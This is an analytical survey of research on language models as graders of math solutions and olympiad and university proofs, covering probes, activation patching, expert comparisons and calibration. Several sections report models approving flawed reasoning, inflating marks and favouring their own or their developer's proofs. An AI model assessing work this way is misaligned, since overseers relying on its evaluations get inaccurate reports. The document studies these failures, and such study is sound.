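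Sun and colleagues conjecture that the training labels are partly responsible. Developers often label a step automatically by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a missing or misplaced step and still get the right answer, so the bad step gets a good label.

### The matchbox cars

In one of the problems, Jeff has 60 matchbox vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the solver must find how many trucks he has. If *t* is the number of trucks, then *t* + 2*t* = 60, so *t* = 20.

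The circular solution doesn't include this equation. It uses a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to justify the claim that there must be 20 trucks, on the grounds that 20 trucks and twice as many cars complete the set of 60, and that any other number would not give the collection in the question.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, gave this solution full marks, crediting the student for a derivation that the model had produced itself. It wrote that the student's explanation was equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60, solved that equation, and confirmed that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles. It called the invented principles unnecessary but took nothing off for them.

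The grade is more reasonable than the jargon makes it look. The solution states that 20 trucks and twice as many cars add up to 60, which is a valid check of the answer, and the problem has only one answer. A teacher might accept guessing and checking, but would take marks off if they wanted to see how the student found 20.

### Does a right answer excuse the steps?

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' errors to answer confirmation, in which a model that can easily solve the problem recognizes that the solution's answer is right and then overlooks or excuses faults in the steps. Their evidence comes from the models' written reasoning and two kinds of experiment on the models' internal workings.

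Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classified the graders' written reasoning by whether the grader had first solved the problem itself or gone through the solution step by step, and by whether it had missed, excused or penalized the flaw. The graders often solved the problem first and then missed or excused the flaw. When the answer was wrong, they still often solved the problem first but rarely excused the flaw.

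In one shuffled solution, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days, and the solution adds up his hours for the first four days before calculating them. GPT-5.4 recalculated every number, found that they matched, labelled the order "not ideal" and gave full marks. In a solution with a missing step, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 detected the omission but inferred that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

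Haiku's labels are a rough guide. They matched a human's labels on 73 of 100 examples for how the grader worked and on 75 for how it treated the flaw. Haiku labeled the GPT-5.4 example a missed flaw, though the model had commented on the order. Haiku's instructions defined solving first as including a failure to examine the student's steps, so the labels are not evidence that solving first leads to that failure. For the closed models, Haiku saw only summaries of the reasoning.

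#### Reading the models' activations

For the internal experiments, Sun and colleagues used four open models. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that tried to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained the probes on flawless solutions that the model had approved and flawed ones that it had rejected. For OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the best probe correctly classified 89% of new solutions that the model had also graded correctly. On flawed solutions that the model had approved, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%.

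Sun and colleagues also tracked the probe's estimate as the model wrote its reasoning. For the wrongly approved solutions, the estimated probability that their reasoning was valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. They conclude that the right answer gradually overrides the model's representation of the bad reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict rather than the validity of the reasoning, since the two always matched in the training examples. Such a probe would fail on exactly the solutions that the model wrongly approved, and its estimate of validity would rise as the model moved towards approval.

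Probes whose training data also included wrongly approved solutions don't have this problem. Each cell in the table gives the share of flawed solutions the model rejected, followed by the share the probe classified as invalid.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% / 97.3% | 88.3% / 95.8% | 100.0% / 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% / 66.4% | 63.0% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 78.0% |
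| Shuffled steps | 22.8% / 84.0% | 17.2% / 84.1% | 50.0% / 92.5% |
| Missing step | 41.1% / 56.9% | 13.7% / 65.5% | 37.5% / 70.0% |

The activations clearly contain information about shuffled steps that doesn't affect the verdict. The models may detect the flaw and still accept the solution, or they may represent the order of the steps, which is visible in the text, without treating it as a fault. For missing premises, the probe did little better than the verdict, so the models seem not to have detected the flaw at all.

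#### Swapping the answer

The other experiment, activation patching, changes the model's activations to see what effect they have. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had approved and made a copy of each with the final answer increased by 1. They ran the model on the copy and stored its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original, replaced the activations at the answer with the stored ones, and had it give its verdict. The flip rate is the share of approvals that turned into rejections.

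| Model | Changing the answer in the text | Patching all layers | Patching one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

These results show that the final answer affects the verdict, but not that a right answer hides a flaw the model would otherwise have caught, because swapping in a wrong answer gives the model a new reason to reject the solution. For example, GPT-oss-20B approved a circular solution to an algebra problem. After the swap, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, but it still did not object to the circular argument. Testing the same swap on flawless solutions would show how many rejections come from the wrong answer alone, but the experiment covered only flawed ones.

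Answer confirmation also does not easily explain why models approve solutions to problems with missing premises. Without the premise, the problem has no solution, so the model cannot solve it and compare answers unless it guesses the missing fact. Patching still flipped between 40% and 60% of these approvals, more likely because the new answer no longer followed from the steps. This fits the evidence in the previous section that models check whether the answer agrees with the working.

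All four kinds of flawed solution had right answers, yet the open models rejected at least 88% of the circular arguments and at most half of the shuffled solutions. Sun and colleagues accept that a right answer alone is not enough to make a model accept a flawed solution. It seems to matter mainly when models tend to tolerate the flaw.

### Is a missing step an error?

A grader may reasonably fill in an omitted step. In the bike problem, the missing line is 40 − 15 = 25, and many teachers would supply it without taking off a mark. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from school solutions that treats skipping a non-essential step as harmless and putting steps out of logical order as an error. By that standard, the shuffled solutions should lose marks, but whether solutions with missing steps should lose marks depends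 on which steps count as essential.

The grading instructions were somewhat unclear, because the rubric listed "logical leaps" among the faults that deserve a 1 but none of the six examples showed a missing step. Human graders also gave these solutions full marks about half the time. Missing steps may be hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of judgments about images, found that they were the hardest flaw for both people and models to detect.

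Missing steps could account for all the flawed solutions that Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro approved, but not all those that GPT-5 and o1 approved. Suppose the 228 solutions with missing steps all deserved full marks and every model gave them full marks. GPT-5 approved about 484 flawed solutions, so it would still have approved about 256 of the remaining 773, or a third. o1 would have approved two-thirds of them. Claude Fable 5 approved only about 166 flawed solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 211, both fewer than 228.

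The prompt for the internal experiments instructed the open models to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if its final answer was right. They still approved between 59% and 86% of the solutions with a missing step.

The human graders were not teachers, and they failed to solve about a fifth of their GSM8K problems, so their scores show how well ordinary adults grade. The next section covers expert graders. Neither the people nor the models graded their own work, so the results measure how well models grade solutions written by others. Self-verification is harder for models because the solver and checker share mistakes.

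### Undergraduates and MATH answers

Models compare better with people on the simpler task of judging whether an answer is right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 MATH problems of medium difficulty. Half of the answers were wrong by design. Each student judged eight answers without working and eight with the model's working. They had at most four minutes per answer and no paper or calculator. Three small models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged the same answers.

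| Grader | Answer only | Answer and working |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, after brief reasoning | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The 55% is low because Zhu and colleagues picked equal numbers of answers that models had judged correctly and incorrectly in immediate verdicts, so immediate verdicts were bound to score near 50%. When the models could reason first, they matched the students when shown only the answers and did about ten points better when also shown the working. The students were probably better than average at this task, since they had to judge at least four out of five MATH answers correctly to enter the study.

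Seeing the working did not help the students. Their accuracy fell from 83.6% to 80.9%, but that is only about four verdicts out of 150, so it isn't good evidence that the working misled them. The lack of improvement is still surprising, because a written solution ought to make an answer easier to check, especially for people who would otherwise have to solve the problem in their heads.

Zhu and colleagues also measured agreement between the models and the students, and found a kappa of 0.48 for answers alone when the models reasoned first. Two graders this accurate would agree about as often if their mistakes were unrelated. With scores of 85.0% and 83.6%, they would both be right on 71.1% of the answers and both wrong on 2.5%, so they would agree on 73.6%. If each grader approved half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be 0.47. The students and the models therefore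 seem to have made largely different mistakes, in which case a person and a model checking together could catch more errors than either alone.

Some training makes wrong answers harder to catch from their working. Zhu and colleagues studied GSM8K answers from several training stages of Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model, focusing on wrong answers that model graders had approved without seeing the working. When shown the working, the graders rejected 71.7% of these answers from one stage, but only 60.2% of those produced after Tulu had trained on preferences between pairs of responses. The training may have made the explanations of wrong answers more convincing.

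### Do better solvers find errors better?

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether six models from 2024 could find the first wrong step in 1,002 incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. GPT-4o found it in 54.5% of them, compared with 18.3% for random guessing. On harder problems from MATH, where solutions averaged about 13 steps instead of 6, GPT-4o found it in 39.3%. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

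The more lasting result is that giving GPT-4o a correct solution raised its accuracy only to 63.6% on GSM8K and 43.7% on MATH, even though it no longer had to solve the problem itself. One difficulty was that the correct solution often used a different method from the incorrect one, so their steps did not line up. When GPT-4o first rewrote the correct solution to follow the incorrect one's method, its accuracy reached 64.6% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH.

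This suggests that solving and grading are partly separate skills, but Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) found a much closer link between them in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* They gave 800 ProcessBench solutions, some of them flawed, to GPT-4 and GPT-5 and asked each model to identify the first wrong step or say there was none. Each model also solved the same problems itself. Both models assessed solutions far more accurately when they had solved the problem correctly. On MATH, one of the two benchmarks, GPT-5 correctly assessed 70.5% of the solutions to problems it had solved and 24.6% of the others. The difference ranged from 34 to 46 percentage points across both models and benchmarks.

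The mix of flawless and flawed solutions could explain this difference by itself. On MATH, GPT-5 correctly recognized 87.4% of the flawless solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones, so its score on any group of problems depended almost entirely on how many of the solutions were flawless. If 79% of the solutions were flawless for the problems GPT-5 had solved and 21.5% for the others, these accuracy rates would give scores of 70.6% and 24.6%, almost exactly those reported. Such a split is likely because models wrote the ProcessBench solutions, and a problem that is hard for GPT-5 was probably hard for them too.

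The scores also look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, which is not believable when the smaller GPT-5-mini solves over 90% of AIME problems. The very low scores for locating errors may come from step numbering, because ProcessBench numbers steps from zero. In a solution that computes tan 315°, GPT-4 found the same mistake as the human annotator, a claim that sine is positive in the fourth quadrant, but called it step 3 instead of step 2. If the models usually counted from one, they would have lost credit for most of the errors they found.

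Srivatsa and colleagues used only incorrect solutions, so the mix of correct and incorrect solutions could not affect their results. Whether a model had solved a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the error in someone else's solution (a correlation below 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match). It was also one of the less useful predictors of finding the error, and mattered much less than how closely the reference solution resembled the incorrect one.

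A model can be much better at solving math problems than at checking solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which specializes in solving them, found the first error in 45.0% of the GSM8K solutions without help, in 30.4% when it had the correct solution, and in 19.1% when it first rewrote that solution to follow the incorrect one. When rewriting, it often kept the original mistake and added later errors that made the final answer correct. In one such case, it got the same step right when solving the problem on its own.

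## How do models compare with expert graders of proofs?

In 2025, models that graded olympiad proofs gave far higher marks than experts did, including to their own proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven reasoning models try each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Four experts graded the proofs. Each had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the last stage of selection for one. Two experts independently graded each proof out of 7, for a maximum total of 42 across the six problems. The olympiad doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one for each problem.

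Three of the models then graded the same proofs. Their prompt included the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded proof. The table shows six of the eleven solvers. Marks that models gave their own proofs are in bold.

| Solver | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | **15.9** |
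| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | **18.4** | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | **19.5** | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points where the experts gave 0.9, or about 22 times as many. Claude 3.7 gave its own proofs 18.4 against the experts' 1.5, and o4-mini gave its own 15.9 against 8.0.

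These figures don't show that o3-mini or Claude 3.7 favoured itself. o3-mini gave its own work 19.5 points, close to the 18.7 it gave the average solver. It marked itself above DeepSeek-R1, although the experts ranked DeepSeek-R1 first and o3-mini last. But it gave nearly all the proofs high marks and could barely tell good ones from bad.

o4-mini came much closer to the experts, but it was more generous to models from OpenAI, its own developer. On average it gave OpenAI's four models 8.5 points more than the experts did, and the other seven models 2.8 points more. The largest excess went to o1-pro rather than to itself. Petrov and colleagues compared the difference with what they got after shuffling the solver labels at random. They estimate that o4-mini gave OpenAI's proofs 41.3% more points, too large an effect to put down to chance. Claude 3.7 gave OpenAI's proofs 8.1% more points, and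 o3-mini, also an OpenAI model, gave them 3.7% fewer.

The solvers almost always claimed to have solved the problem, regardless of how the experts judged the proof. Newer models do this less. On a MathArena test that asks for proofs of false statements, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 responses.

### How often are the experts wrong?

Experts make mistakes too, which limits how closely any grader can match them. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges with olympiad experience label 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Six models had written the proofs, for 1,010 competition problems. A second judge graded about a tenth of the proofs, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of those.

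Suppose that every judge is wrong with the same probability *p*, and that one judge's mistakes are independent of another's. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904.

This simplifies to *p*² − *p* + 0.048 = 0, which gives *p* = (1 − √0.808) / 2 ≈ 0.05. Each judge would then be wrong about 5% of the time.

The independence assumption matters because two judges can overlook the same flaw. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the 9.6% of proofs on which they disagreed account for an error rate of 4.8% per judge. Proofs that both judges got wrong add to that rate. If the judges' errors are independent, these make up about 0.3% of proofs. If both judges missed the same flaw in 3% of proofs, the error rate would be 7.8%, and agreement would still be 90.4%.

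Two judges probably missed some of the same errors. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and two careful readers may well overlook the same one. Many of the judges also read a list of possible problems that o4-mini had written for each proof. The researchers found no significant change in how often judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts after they introduced these lists.

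The same calculation puts the models' scores in perspective. On 292 test proofs, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels 89.3% of the time in one pass and 90.8% of the time by majority vote over five passes. That doesn't mean GPT-5 was wrong about 9% of the time, because some of the labels are wrong. Even a perfect grader would match them only about 95% of the time. If *g* is the model's error rate and its mistakes are independent of the judges', then

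(1 − 0.05)(1 − *g*) + 0.05*g* = 0.908,

which gives *g* ≈ 0.05. By this estimate, GPT-5 and a human judge make mistakes at about the same rate. The estimate is rough. With 292 proofs, the margin of error on the 90.8% is about 3 points either way, which puts *g* anywhere from about 1% to 8%. It would also be too low if GPT-5 and the judges tended to miss the same flaws.

Other models did worse. By majority vote, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 88.1% of the labels, o3 84.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 75.0%. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, matched 60.8%. Rejecting every proof would have matched 64%, because only 36% of the test proofs were correct.

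### Models that judge their own proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues also broke down the verdicts of four models by which model wrote the proof. Each row of the table gives one judge's figures, with those for its own proofs in bold.

| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | o4-mini's proofs | o3's proofs | Qwen3-235B's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **79.4%** | 87.1% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| o4-mini | 86.9% | **81.3%** | 83.1% | 84.1% |
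| o3 | 85.9% | 84.8% | **76.9%** | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0% | 81.9% | 79.1% | **84.4%** |

Gemini, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate on their own proofs, while Qwen3 was most accurate on its own. The difficulty of the proofs doesn't explain why the three did worst on their own, because each was also the least accurate of the four judges on the proofs it wrote. On o3's proofs, for example, Gemini was correct 91.6% of the time and o3 76.9%.

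The 292 proofs come from several solvers, so each accuracy figure covers only a few dozen proofs, too few for the gap between Gemini's 79.4% and 80.6% to be meaningful. The table also doesn't show whether the judges were too lenient or too strict with their own proofs, since rejecting a valid proof lowers accuracy as much as accepting a flawed one.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) used grades instead of verdicts, so it shows whether models grade too high or too low. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each tried 145 competition problems, and five experts graded the resulting 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The same three models then graded the proofs using a reference solution and a marking scheme. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average size of the grader's error in points. The second is its bias, which is positive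 if the grader gave higher marks than the experts.

| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | **1.12 / −0.37** | 0.78 / +0.31 | 0.99 / −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 / −0.09 | **1.62 / +1.42** | 1.18 / +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 / +0.23 | 1.43 / +0.96 | **1.50 / +0.99** |

Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 each made their largest grading errors on their own proofs. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 marked their own proofs too high, while o3 marked its own too low.

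The proofs themselves explain part of this pattern, since all three graders were more lenient with Gemini's proofs than with o3's. If the bias in each cell depended only on the grader's general leniency and on how leniently all three graders treated that solver, o3 would have marked its own proofs down by 0.55 points, while Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 would have marked theirs up by 1.06 and 0.76. The actual figures are between 0.2 and 0.4 points higher in all three cases. By this measure, even o3 slightly favored its own proofs, though an effect this small in a table of nine numbers could be chance.

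### Verdicts are easier than grades

GPT-5's near-human score seems to contradict the inflated marks that Petrov and colleagues found. Dekoninck and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, give a few reasons for the difference. The earlier test used older models, only six problems and less carefully prepared prompts. Its graders also had a harder task, because they had to give each proof a mark from 0 to 7 rather than just accept or reject it.

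*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the last reason. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade two sets of proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme. The first was 90 of its own solutions to problems from the IMO shortlist, the pool from which the IMO's problems are chosen. The second was proofs by various models for the 2025 IMO and USA olympiads. Experts had given many of the 2025 proofs 0 points, and the researchers kept only about one in seven of those. On both sets, Gemini gave too many points to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4, but was much more accurate on those that deserved 5 or more. It would have done well if it had only had to judge whether a proof reached 5 points.

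The model graded poorly. On the 2025 proofs that remained, its mark was within one point of the experts' only 31.7% of the time. Giving every proof the most common mark would have been that close 56% of the time. The model did better on its own 90 solutions, where it was within one point 50% of the time, compared with 31% for giving every solution the same mark, but its average error there was still 1.8 points.

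Mahdavi and colleagues explain that a grader can check a complete proof line by line, but to give fair credit for an incomplete one, it must also know how much is missing. That may require finishing the proof by the solver's method. A model that can solve the problem another way may still not know whether the attempt was nearly finished or used an approach that could not work.

Grades are more useful than correct-or-incorrect labels for picking the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and then choose among them. When o3 labelled each proof only as correct or incorrect, the proofs it chose earned an average of 2.48 points out of 7 from experts. When it graded them from 0 to 7, using a method called ProofGrader, its choices averaged 4.14. Choosing the proofs with the highest expert grades would have given 4.62. Grades can separate a proof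 worth 5 points from one worth 7 even when the model would label both correct. ProofGrader's marking scheme also contributed to the gain, since o3 chose clearly worse proofs when it graded without one.

### Averages hide errors on single proofs

Some of the best results for model graders come from averages over many proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad problems with marking guidelines. Experts and an automatic grader both marked proofs by 14 public models. The automatic grader runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and sees a reference solution and the guidelines. Its average marks for the 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. For 170 of Google DeepMind's internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

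Each of these averages covers 30 problems, and averaging removes most of the random error. If a grader is typically off by 2 points on a single proof and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs is typically off by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. Inflating every score by the same amount also doesn't change a correlation. A grader that gave every proof one point more than the experts did would still have a correlation of 1 with them. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that their grader tends to overestimate scores. The correlations show that it can rank models well, which is a different task from grading one proof.

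They also compared all 840 marks one by one in a confusion matrix with four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). The grader most often confused incorrect proofs with partial ones. These errors have little effect on the score because the two categories differ by only one point.

Other grading errors were larger. In one proof, the solver knew that a quantity *A* was at least as large as both *B* and *C*, and concluded that *B* was at least as large as *C*. This does not follow (5 is larger than both 2 and 3, but 2 is not larger than 3), and the automatic grader missed the mistake. In another proof, the solver used a new method that the guidelines did not cover and left out a condition in a key lemma. The human grader gave it 6 out of 7 because the gap was easy to fill and the rest of the argument was complete, but the automatic grader marked the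 whole solution as wrong.

Luong and colleagues built a second test, IMO-GradingBench, that scores graders on single proofs. It has 1,000 proofs, spread about evenly over the four categories, and graders get no reference solution or guidelines. Of the five models tested, o3 did best, choosing the right category for 54.0% of the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%, and guessing would give about 25%. The test is strict, since calling a correct proof almost correct counts as a full error, but these scores are still far lower than one might expect from the correlations. The researchers attribute the difference to the lack of averaging and to the missing reference solutions and guidelines.

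### What a marking scheme changes

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of the missing material separately by giving the same graders different amounts of help. The table shows the average bias in points.

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
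| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, every model graded too generously. The marking scheme removed most of this bias, while a reference solution alone removed much less. With both, o3's bias almost disappeared, and the share of its marks within one point of the experts' rose from 49.5% to 76.5%.

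The marking scheme made o3 stricter on weak proofs and more generous on strong ones. Without the scheme, o3 gave proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. For proofs worth 5 to 7 points, its marks were 0.8 points lower without the scheme than with it. Its marks without the scheme were therefore closer to the middle, as a grader's might be if it could not tell how close a proof was to complete.

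In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 scored 89.3% without a reference solution and 89.0% with one. The reference may have made little difference because the grader only had to accept or reject each proof, not measure partial progress.

A marking scheme doesn't make up for a weak grader. GPT-4o still gave 1.8 points too many with both kinds of help, and o3-mini and Claude 3.7 inflated the olympiad marks despite having the same kinds of help.

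#### Balanced errors

ProofGrader takes the median of five marks from o3, which sees both the reference solution and the marking scheme. Its average error is 0.93 points, and 77.7% of its marks are within one point of the experts'. When two experts graded the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The bias is close to zero because errors in both directions cancel out. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which at least two of the five marks differed from the experts' by 2 points or more. Too much credit (10.8%) and too little (12.2%) were about equally common. ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false. It gave too little when it counted one flaw twice or required a justification for every tiny step.

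How closely o3 agrees with the experts also depends on whether it uses their marking scheme. A model had drafted the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts used them as a guide. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problems, its marks moved further from the experts'. Two reasonable schemes can divide the 7 points differently, so some of the disagreement between graders does not come from missed errors.

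### University proofs

Model graders have done worse on university mathematics, even with marking schemes. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 problems, from late undergraduate to early graduate level. All 48 human graders had at least taken PhD-level courses, and each graded only proofs in their own field. They scored each proof from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled any disagreement. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

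| Grader | Proofs passed | False approval rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate rates follow from the other figures by the first section's formula for self-assessed accuracy, which works for any grader. DeepSeek-V3 passed about 40% of the flawed proofs and failed an eighth of the good ones. Its pass rate was the closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues call the best alignment, but only because these two kinds of error cancelled out. GPT-5.2 Pro passed more proofs in total but made fewer errors of each kind, and it agreed with the experts on about 82% of verdicts.

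Mistakes by the experts could explain only part of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% false approval rate. If the experts mislabeled 5% of good proofs and 5% of bad ones, about 11% of the proofs they failed would be sound, and a perfect grader would appear to have a false approval rate of 11%. The experts' true error rate is probably below 5%, because a third expert settled disagreements.

GPT-5 did much better on the Open Proof Corpus. It disagreed with 9.2% of the labels, and 64% of the proofs were incorrect, so its false approval rate was at most about 14%. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the university proofs were near misses. They scored around 0.75 because the structure was sound but a step failed, for example because the solver confused pointwise with uniform convergence. The judges were just as lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked them only to pass or fail each proof, so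 the scoring scale was not the cause.

Whether the models graded more leniently or more strictly than the experts depended on the field, so an average over all fields would hide both kinds of error. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were stricter than the experts by about 0.15. Experts in that field often accept a routine step in a contour integral without seeing it written out, but the models took off points for omitting it.

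Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

#### Does a model favour its own family?

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether judges favoured solvers from the same developer. Their regression controlled for the experts' score for each proof and each judge's general strictness. The remaining effect of sharing a developer was between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between −0.1 and +0.2 points on a 7-point scale.

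This is much weaker than o4-mini's preference for OpenAI's proofs in 2025, and about the size of the self-favouring that remains in Ma and colleagues' grades after the adjustment above. But it is evidence about how models grade their own family more than about how they grade themselves, because only Gemini 3.0 Pro was both a solver and a judge. The other same-family pairs were different models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging Claude Sonnet 4.5. Also, a judge that is equally lenient towards every solver can still approve many of its own wrong proofs.

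### Deliberate errors

When researchers test graders on proofs that models wrote, they can't choose which errors the proofs contain. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad problems and introduced errors themselves. They picked a target grade at random and damaged the parts of the proof that carried the corresponding points, for instance by applying a lemma without justification. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs.

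The experts' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%, close to the 87.5% that Ma and colleagues found. None of the 20 models in the study matched the experts' agreement. Every model scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

With only 48 proofs, the gap between the experts and the best model could be due to chance. Most models were much further behind. With the full marking materials and a majority vote over 16 marks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro 0.45 and Kimi K2.5 0.28. Model graders are not always lenient: on average, Kimi K2.5 marked the proofs 2.2 points too high, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked them 0.6 points too low.

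Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the reference solution and marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made up content in their responses.

The proofs in this test are probably harder to grade than most. A correct solution that has been altered to make it wrong still looks like the reference solution in most places, while a proof from a model that can't solve the problem often takes a wrong approach from the start.

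### Taking the lowest mark

One way to deal with lenient graders is to use several and keep the lowest mark. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* describes a procedure that follows MathArena's method for the 2026 USA olympiad. Two strong models grade each proof against a marking scheme written by human experts, and the lower mark counts. Under this rule, MiniMax M3 scored 36 out of 42. Human experts gave the best model in the 2025 test 12.6, though on different problems.

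The rule reduces false approvals but adds false rejections. Suppose each grader had GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates on the university proofs and the graders' errors were independent. Two graders would both pass a flawed proof 0.38² = 14% of the time, instead of 38% for one. But at least one would fail a sound proof 17% of the time, instead of 9%. A third grader would change the two rates to about 5% and 24%. With real graders, false approvals would fall by less, because models tend to miss some of the same errors.

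People still need to review the cases where graders disagree, and the human mark is not always right. Dekoninck and colleagues compared MathArena's model judge with a human annotator on 100 responses to false statements. The task was to classify each response, for example as a claimed proof or an admission of failure, which is easier than checking a proof. The judge and the annotator disagreed on five responses, and a second look showed that the annotator had been wrong on three.

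Organisers still rely on experts to grade proofs in research mathematics. Scientific American reported in 2026 that First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, paid mathematicians to grade the proofs. The graders met at Harvard for two days of intensive review, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. One team member called the grading "a painful, thankless task".

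## How far does a model's stated confidence exceed its accuracy?

Most people can't ask an expert to grade a model's answer, so they often have to rely on the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. On hard problems, that estimate is usually far too high. Models that answer most of a problem set wrong often report an average confidence above 60%. On easy problems, the estimate is closer to the model's actual accuracy, and for some models it is too low.

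### Asking for a number, a phrase or a verdict

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage or a phrase such as "very high", or by reading the probability it assigns to the word "True" when it judges its answer. The percentage a model writes need not match how often answers given that percentage are right.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct gives useful information about which answers are right. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that models are often overconfident when they have to state their confidence as a number.

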